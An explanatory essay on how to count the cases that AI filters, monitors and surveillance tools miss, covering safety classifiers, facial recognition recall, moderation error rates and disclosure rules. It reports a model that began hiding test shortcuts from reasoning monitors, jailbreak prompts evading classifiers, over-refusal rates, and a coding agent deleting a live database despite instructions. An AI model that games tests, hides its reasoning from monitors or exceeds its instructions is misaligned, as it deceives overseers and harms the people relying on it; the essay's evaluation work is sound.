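Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its models to block requests for help with things like chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it reported both missed attacks and mistaken refusals for an early version. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant.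 A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic.

These figures are much better than a count of blocked requests, but the two error rates come from different sets of prompts. The real share of dangerous requests is not public. If it were 1 in 10,000, a million requests would include 100 dangerous ones, and the system would stop about 96 of them.

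| Harmless requests refused | Number per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | about 2.5% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | about 16% |

Most refusals would be mistakes in both cases. That may be acceptable, because a refused student loses a few minutes, while a successful request for help with a weapon could be catastrophic. But with so many mistakes, refusals would be a bad basis for banning people or reporting them to the police.

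The 96 is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on dangerous requests resembling the artificial ones. A filter that stops 95.6% of a fixed set of prompts may stop a much smaller share from an attacker who keeps changing their approach until something works.

A filter also has to be running. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The effect of such a gap depends on how much traffic it lets through. If a tenth of dangerous requests never reached the filter, one that stops 95.6% of the dangerous requests it examines would stop only 86% overall. Testing the filter alone would not detect this, so a company should publish the share of traffic its filters examine alongside their error rates.

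### When the count falls and the behaviour continues

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, such as plans to rig a test instead of solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

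A company that counted only the shortcuts its monitors could read about would have reported a 61% improvement. The real change depends on how the two figures fit together. Suppose that the percentages are shares of all shortcuts taken, and that the model took every shortcut it discussed. For every 1,000 shortcuts before, there would then be:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 888 | 346 | −61% |
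| Taken without mention | 112 | 198 | +77% |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 544 | −46% |

On this reading, the model took fewer shortcuts overall, but the drop was smaller than the monitors indicated, and hidden shortcuts became more common. If the model had discussed many shortcuts it never took, the total might not have fallen at all. Google cites the episode as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

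The same thing can happen with people. If Anthropic bans everyone who asks openly for help with fraud, some will learn to describe the same task in innocent terms, and bans for fraud might then fall while fraud stays constant. A falling count is better evidence of improvement when the company has a second measure that the training or the bans could not have influenced. For the shortcuts, that means checking what the model did as well as what it wrote.

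### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies' risk reports rely heavily on internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen some of this evidence at Anthropic. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a staff survey as part of its evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests.

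Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Although this is below two, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

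The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

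METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa gives the figures behind this estimate.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
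| Benchmark scores, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, on all the evidence | about 2 times |
| Informal staff polls about personal productivity | about 12 times |

The polls measured something else, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still wait a week for a training run.

The choice of baseline matters here, as it did in Croydon. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. METR also had to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as hiring. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without the extra help from AI. Anthropic's own staff did not agree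 on AI's share.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but could not reveal what had been redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether AI R&D will keep accelerating.

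Outsiders can follow the argument from benchmark scores, but those scores are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR narrowed this to "about twice" partly with evidence that nobody else can examine, though it said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

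A committee of the British parliament asked for the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the details could help other developers speed up. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and said that Anthropic broadly agrees with its conclusions. In a reply of the same title that day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for keeping the details from competitors is plausible, but it is weaker when applied to a committee that would not publish them.

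METR's work was still useful because readers of the public reports could not have discovered the miscounted survey answer or the 1.97 figure. But "independently reviewed" can describe very different arrangements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, which is reassuring about that review, but readers cannot see reviews that a company vetoes.

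More access would not solve everything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A reviewer can check whether 1.97 follows from a company's figures, but the claim that "catastrophic risk is low" is much harder to check because there is no settled method for measuring that risk.

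### A registry of AI agent failures

Critics of AI companies often rely on lists of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of failures and security problems involving AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running commands or sending emails. In the main group of 336 records, where a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved real harm to someone.

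The paper explicitly warns against reading the 24% figure as the rate at which AI agents cause harm. Its sample comes from public disclosures, which don't show how many times people used agents without incident, and companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked. The full set of records shows that even the 24% depends mostly on how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
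|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Security flaw reported to the developer | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share of records with real harm in the full set would fall from 38% to 27%, even though agents were no safer. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. One security research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the main group, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the main group's share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

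The registry offers little evidence that more autonomous agents are more dangerous. In the main group, 8% of records about simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems, but many of the assistant records are reports of flaws that nobody had exploited. When the authors gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types, using the full set of records, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. This adjustment is not very reliable, because a few combinations of autonomy level and disclosure type contain too few records.

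Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate reports, so that an event with heavy press coverage counts once, and excluded leads without a source they could retrieve. They disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in agents looking dangerous. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so they rightly do not present this check as independent agreement.

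The registry is more useful for finding kinds of failure that safety tests leave out, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a safety test for agents, involve an attacker who hides instructions in material the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including one in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

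## How can missed cases be counted?

Misses are hard to count because people seldom check the cases that a system did not flag. Officers stop the person the camera flags, and security staff open the alert on their screen. Recall calculated from checked cases alone is usually too high, a problem medical researchers call *verification bias*.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The last row below shows the biopsy results scaled up to everyone scanned.

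| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy | about 67 | about 50 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, 50 of them in people with abnormal scans, so recall seems to be 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of the others. Adjusting for this difference gives an estimate of 67 cancers caught out of 117, or 57%. The true recall may be between these two figures, because the 40 people who had a biopsy despite a normal scan probably had some other reason for it. The correction is also fragile, since one more cancer among those 40 would add ten to the estimated misses.

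The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Police studies have also had this problem. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, two of the three studies gave toxicology tests only to people whom officers had already judged to be on drugs, so researchers could not have found the drug users whom officers missed.

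### Planting known cases

A tester who plants known cases knows how many the system should find and can calculate recall directly. The planted cases need to resemble real ones, and the system has to run at its usual settings.

Essex Police commissioned two such tests of their facial recognition software, made by Corsight. In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the recall as 50.7%. For the other test, the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on the video it had used to test London's system. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a recall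 of 89.3% at the same threshold.

The difference greatly affects the number of misses. In an equality impact assessment, Essex Police (2026) reported 350 positive alerts and four false ones from 76 deployments.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People planted | 188 | 401, about ten walks each |
| Setting | Chelmsford, February 2025, live | London and Cardiff, summer 2022, recorded |
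| Recall at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Misses implied by 350 correct alerts | about 340 | about 42 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The threshold can't explain it either, because recall in the laboratory's test stayed between 83% and 94% at every threshold from 45 to 63. But the test conditions were favourable. The watchlist photographs were police-style portraits taken the same day, the weather was bright, and the testers asked people not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. Even so, recall ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. A wanted person with a five-year-old custody photograph, walking through Chelmsford in February, might well be harder to recognise.

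The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) sensibly suggested that the police bring both teams together to find out why the results differed. Essex Police says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), its public summary of the two tests, that both showed the algorithm performing "at a high level". That description is too generous for one of the tests, in which the cameras missed about half the people they were meant to find.

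The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the results the company announced from scanning 353,000 faces. Those results are consistent with either recall figure.

Planted cases can also show whom a system tends to miss, which deployment records can't. In the Cambridge test, the cameras' recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black participants than for white participants. The laboratory's test also found a higher rate for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%), but its differences between groups were not statistically significant.

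In computer security, the planted cases are simulated attacks. A company can hire people to break into its network without warning the staff who watch for intruders. Suppose the hired team tries 20 techniques and the staff notice 14. Recall is 70%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. The test also covers only techniques the team thought of. Anthropic's 10,000 artificial prompts had the same limitation.

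### Checking a sample of what was not flagged

Reviewers can also look for real cases among those the system did not flag. The deployer has to keep the unflagged cases long enough to draw a sample, and the reviewers must be able to recognise a real case.

Suppose a filter examines 1,000,000 messages and flags 2,000. Reviewers confirm that 1,600 of those are harmful. They then check a random sample of 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged messages and find four harmful ones.

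estimated misses = 998,000 × 4 / 10,000 ≈ 400

estimated recall = 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 80%

Four harmful messages are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers drew many samples of 10,000, some would contain one harmful message and others eight or nine. The 95% range for the number of misses is about 110 to 1,020, so recall could be anywhere from 61% to 94%.

The reviewers could use their time better by checking more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. Suppose 20,000 unflagged messages scored in this range. The reviewers check 2,000 of them and 8,000 of the rest, the same total as before.

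| Unflagged messages | Total | Checked | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| All others | 978,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each harmful message found in the band now represents ten misses instead of about 100. The recall estimate is still 80%, but combining the uncertainty of the two groups gives a range of about 65% to 85%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second group, because its 978,000 messages could still contain several hundred misses even though reviewers found none in the 8,000 they checked. If they checked 100,000 and still found none, the range would shrink to about 75% to 85%.

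The estimate is unbiased only if each group's count of harmful messages is divided by that group's own sampling rate. Applying the pooled rate of 40 harmful messages per 10,000 checked to the whole set would give about 4,000 misses, ten times too many.

How much it helps to sample messages by score depends on how well the scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones. In a simulation in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling equally from ten score bands reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that favouring high-scoring cases cut the error of an estimate by a factor of 8 to 13 when reviewers could label only 100 cases, but that simply dividing the cases into groups brought no improvement.

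Essex Police once ran a check of this kind, though it covered only faces that scored near the threshold. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force replayed the day's video against the same watchlist with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The live system had raised five alerts, one of them for the wrong person. The replay raised the same five and four more for people who appeared to be on the list, though the police couldn't be certain. If all four were on the list, the live system had caught four people and missed at least four, so its recall was at most 50%.

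By the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 should lose only about one in 16 of the people recognised at 40. Southend seems closer to the Cambridge result, but eight people are far too few to be sure. The replay was possible only because Essex keeps its video for up to 31 days. The system deletes the face data of anyone it doesn't match, as the Western Australian system does.

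### How common is banned content?

Social media companies check random samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to banned content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that 7 to 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook between April and June 2026 were of content that broke its rules on nudity and sexual activity, down from 10 to 11 at the end of 2025. For violent and graphic content, prevalence rose from 15 to 16 views per 10,000 to 20 to 21, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

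These figures are more informative than a count of posts removed because they describe what users still saw. They don't give recall, though, because calculating it in views would require knowing how many views each removed post would have received if Meta had left it up.

Reported prevalence can also change when only the measurement method has changed. According to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta reported increases in several categories in late 2025 and attributed them largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports will reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. To keep the figures comparable, Meta should also apply the old method to some of the new samples.

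Pinterest already uses a language model to label its samples. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that samples popular and risky posts more heavily and then corrects for this. The language model cut labelling costs more than tenfold, which makes much larger samples affordable. (Pinterest keeps the resulting prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.)

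The base rate matters here too, and Dobi and colleagues warn that a reviewer's false positives can outnumber the real cases when those are rare. In the worked example, a reviewer who wrongly marked one harmless message in 5,000 would produce about two of the four "misses". A second person could check those four in minutes. Finding harmful messages that the reviewer overlooked is harder, because it means checking the other 9,996 again.

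### Estimating the total from an overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called *capture-recapture*. A deployer can do the same with two detectors. If they confirm *n*₁ and *n*₂ real cases, and *m* of those cases are the same, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

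Suppose a second filter finds 1,000 harmful messages in the million, including 800 of the 1,600 that the first filter found. The first filter caught 80% of what the second one found. If that share holds for all harmful messages, the total is 1,600 / 0.8 = 2,000. The two filters together found 1,800, so both missed about 200.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the basic method. The population must stay the same between catches, every case must be equally easy to catch, the two catches must be independent, and records must be matched correctly. AI detectors are likely to break the second and third assumptions. Both would fail if, for example, half of 2,000 harmful messages used plain wording and half used coded wording, and two filters were each good at catching the plain ones and bad at catching the coded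 ones.

| | Total | Found by filter A | Found by filter B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| Coded wording | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 820 |

The formula gives a total of about 1,220 and a recall of 82% for each filter, but the true recall is 50%. Two language models trained on similar data could easily share a weakness like this. Record errors can instead make the estimated total too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains a simple case, in which false entries in the second list never match anything in the first. If a fifth of the second list is false, the estimated total is 25% too high.

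Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents' activity logs. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and repeatedly cut off the components that forward the logs, so about 7% of actions, on average, appeared in no record. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions, between 316 and 353 per run. Theodoro based the estimate on the overlap between the logs and the traces that actions left, such as changed data and sent messages.

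The 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. But when the estimate relied only on two activity logs that lost records in the same outages, the range contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low.

The output may not reveal such a failure. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no lasting trace. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but was barely wider than before. A deployer therefore has to justify the assumption that the two detectors are independent by explaining how they work. The safest second detector is a random sample checked by people, because the selection doesn't depend on what the first detector caught.

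### Matching against later records

Some missed cases come to light later, when a victim complains or a company discloses a break-in. A deployer can collect these reports and count how many of the cases its system had flagged at the time. ShotSpotter's 66% recall in Oakland (351 of 532 confirmed shootings) came from police records of this kind.

Even that recall figure may be too high, because an alert sends officers to look for evidence. Suppose police confirm 80% of the shootings that set off an alert but only 60% of the others. There would then be about 439 shootings with an alert and 302 without, and recall would be 59%. The later record needs to come from someone who would have made it with or without an alert, such as a hospital that treats a gunshot wound.

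Medical researchers use later records when a definitive test would be too invasive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers followed up the other 74 and counted a scan as correct if no sign of a clot appeared. This is much better than leaving those patients out, but a scan that missed a clot would still count as correct if the clot dissolved unnoticed.

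A security company could do something similar by listing every customer that disclosed a break-in during a year and checking which ones it had alerted before they found out some other way. If it had alerted 35 of 50, its recall for disclosed break-ins would be 70%. Recall could be much lower for espionage, where intruders try to stay hidden for years and the victim may never have anything to disclose. User reports also miss cases. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report content they were looking for.

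## Who can require full figures, and why are they withheld?

Deployers can't publish how many cases their systems missed if they never counted them. But many also withhold figures they already have, such as how many of their alerts were wrong, and some of their reasons are much better than others.

### "Bad actors" could use it

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and sells them to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In an open letter, Evolv (2024) accused IPVM, a trade publication that had written about 100 articles on the company, of giving "bad actors" a roadmap. The letter cited the attempt to blow up an airliner with a non-metallic bomb on Christmas Day 2009, after al-Qaeda had learned online that most airports would not detect one. Evolv let its more than 700 customers see what the scanners can and cannot do, but thought this information should be kept from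 the public.

A list of the guns that a school's weapons scanner misses at each setting would help someone choose a gun, so there is a good argument for withholding such details. An overall false alarm rate, however, would not help anyone bring in a weapon. An overall miss rate is in between, because an attacker could learn the odds from it but not how to improve them. Publishing it might embolden a few people, but it would also warn parents and staff that the school needs other precautions.

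Evolv did not consistently apply the argument that test results are too dangerous to publish. In 2022 it released a 25-page report on a test at a stadium in Ohio, in which its scanners did fairly well. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes an unreleased 52-page version, in which the scanners missed two very small handguns on two attempts and detected only 58% of knives. The public knows this because a university mistakenly sent the longer report to IPVM. By Evolv's argument, good results would be dangerous to publish too, since they show an attacker which weapons to avoid.

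Delaying publication works well for software flaws, because a patch eventually makes the details harmless. A security scanner's weak spots may last for years, so it makes more sense to give the detailed results to customers and an independent auditor, and to publish rates for broad categories such as guns and knives.

### Confidentiality, small numbers and missing records

A security company may have promised not to reveal a customer's break-in, and police can't discuss a live investigation. These are reasons to leave out names and delay some case details, but publishing the total number of alerts across hundreds of customers reveals nothing about any one of them. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests, but a police force that signs one has chosen to accept that restriction.

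Requiring full figures is harder to justify when they would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic argued that the details it redacted from METR's review would help competitors. A reviewer who reads everything and publishes a conclusion is a reasonable substitute for full disclosure, provided the company can't veto publication.

Small numbers can identify people. If Western Australia's police published a table of the nine people they wrongly flagged by age, ethnicity and shopping centre, a neighbour might recognise one. Statisticians usually solve this by merging groups or covering a longer period. Hiding a single cell is not enough if the total is published, because anyone can subtract the other cells from it. London's police disclosed, without identifying anyone, that eight of the ten people they wrongly flagged were Black. Privacy can't explain a missing denominator, because nobody can be identified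 from a total of four million faces.

Other deployers can't give full figures because they never recorded what happened. A deployer who openly admits this is more honest than one who publishes only arrests. The explanation is fair for past results but poor a year later, when the deployer has had time to start keeping records. Sampling also takes less time than it might seem. Checking 10,000 unflagged messages at half a minute each would take about 83 hours.

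Deployers probably publish success counts without totals largely because the counts alone are easier to sell, though none says so. A company that publishes its miss rate also looks worse than rivals that publish nothing, which is a good reason to require the same figure from every company.

### The case against Evolv

Under American law, companies mostly don't have to disclose their error rates, but they can be punished for false advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Evolv in November 2024 and settled the case at the same time. According to the FTC, Evolv had claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

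The FTC's evidence included an October 2022 incident in which a school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials responded by making the scanners more sensitive, which produced "a 50% false alarm rate". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises a further charge about the stadium test. Evolv had advertised the testers as "fully independent", but allegedly helped to design the test and worked with them to remove negative findings from the report.

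The FTC's own 50% figure lacks a stated denominator. If 1,000 pupils arrive, two carry knives, and the scanner detects both, the figure could mean 499 false alarms (half of the harmless pupils) or two (half of all alarms). Ferguson calls it a false positive rate, which suggests the first reading, but people often use that term for both.

The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires any claims Evolv makes about detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results not to be misleading and to be supported by competent and reliable evidence. Some schools could also cancel their contracts within 60 days. Schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying could not, presumably because they had already had a chance to evaluate them.

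Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and did not have to pay a penalty or refunds. Ferguson explains that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling stopped the FTC from using this kind of lawsuit to recover money for past violations. But the order has the force of law, so a court can punish Evolv for breaking it.

The order does not require Evolv to publish any figures, and a count is among the easiest claims to support. Evolv (2026) announced in May that customers had used its scanners to "tag" more than 1.7 million weapons since 2021, and that it had screened over four billion people since 2019, or roughly 2,400 people for every weapon. The announcement does not include a false alarm rate or a miss rate. If the scanners had wrongly stopped 1% of visitors, there would have been about 40 million false alarms, or about 24 for each weapon tagged.

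### When a company advertises its accuracy

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53% accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test set split evenly between human and AI writing. The FTC's final order bars unsupported claims and requires Workado to keep its evidence and send the agency four yearly compliance reports. It doesn't require Workado to publish how often the tool labels human writing as AI-generated, which is the figure a student would most want to know.

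Texas went further in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI writes summaries of hospital patients' conditions. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. To assess that claim, a reader would need to know what the 100,000 were (summaries, sentences or patients), who decided which errors were severe, and how many outputs they checked. By the rule of three used earlier for Sussex Police, Pieces would need about 300,000 outputs without a severe error to support the claim.

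WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, Pieces must define any measure of its AI's performance that it advertises and disclose how the measure was calculated. It can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. The settlement applies only to Pieces, and only if it advertises a figure.

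The FTC still brings such cases under the Trump administration. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many concerned claims made to other businesses, which matters because organisations buy most of the systems in this field. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a narrower approach than before. In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after deciding that possible misuse by customers does not by itself make a tool illegal. The government has also told the agency to review its older orders. The order against Evolv seems fairly safe, since Ferguson supported it in full and now chairs the FTC.

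### Europe's error rates for content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act comes much closer to requiring full figures. It requires online services to report any automated moderation they use, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Since July 2025, services have had to fill in a template with the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and the method used to calculate them. The largest platforms report twice a year and must break the figures down by language. Their next reports, for July to December 2026, are due by the end of February 2027.

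*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports on this template from eight large platforms. The first three columns below show figures reported by four of those platforms. The last column shows the share of tested posts that must have broken the rules if the platform measured all three figures on the same posts.

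| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

For every 100 posts that YouTube's software correctly removed, these figures imply about 16 wrong removals and 66,600 misses. Accuracy can still be 98.92% if the test covered about 6.2 million posts, nearly all of them harmless. Software that removed nothing would also have scored 98.92% on that test.

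Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts. For every 100 correct removals, they imply about six wrong ones and five misses. Accuracy would then be at least 100 out of about 112, or 90%, because every harmless post the software rightly left alone would raise it. But Snapchat reported 84%. It may have used different samples for different measures, or averaged figures from several countries.

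These figures don't show that TikTok misses far less than YouTube. If 96% of the posts in TikTok's test broke the rules, it probably tested posts that had already been flagged, so its recall would leave out violations nobody noticed. YouTube may have counted every post that a person removed as a miss by the software. A platform that measures its misses strictly will look worse than one that doesn't, which gives platforms a reason to measure less strictly.

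The law permits all this because it doesn't define accuracy, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. A platform could report the share of its decisions that it did not overturn on appeal as its accuracy, and then raise that figure by rejecting more appeals. It also doesn't have to set a target in advance, so readers may have no target to judge its results against.

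Appeals show that platforms make many mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that, over two years, users contested about 165 million decisions and platforms reversed around 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. But people contest the decisions they think are wrong, so 30% is not the error rate for all decisions.

Trujillo and colleagues also found plenty of gaps in what platforms filed:

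- Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all.
- YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules. In the EU's public database, which should contain the same actions, there were 170,000.
- YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google complained that the Commission had not explained precisely how to count users.

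The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties in the Act unrelated to error rates. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. KPMG (2026) notes that Temu and XNXX, whose first audit reports were due in 2025, had published none by that December.

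### Police and government systems

The EU's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and only where national law permits it. A court or independent authority must approve each use. National regulators send the Commission a yearly report with the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results, and the Commission publishes totals. A force could comply fully without anyone learning how many faces it scanned or how many people it wrongly stopped.

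The Act requires police to send regulators a yearly report on their use of systems that search recorded images, without sensitive operational details. It doesn't list the figures this report must contain. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves it to 2 December 2027. Police therefore probably don't have to file yet. Manufacturers will also have to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions, which go to the police, not the public.

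In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, which includes many uses in law enforcement. It gave agencies a year to begin testing these systems before use, assessing their impact and monitoring them afterwards. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses and a summary of the waivers, but they don't have to publish the test results. The memorandum doesn't apply to city police, so it would not have produced any of the figures from Los Angeles or Oakland.

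Local authorities used their own powers to get those figures. An Oakland ordinance requires the city's police to report on surveillance technology every year, and the inspector general in Los Angeles and the comptroller in New York could examine police records directly. Direct access is often more useful than a reporting duty, because an auditor can see that "no action taken" is just the default answer on a form.

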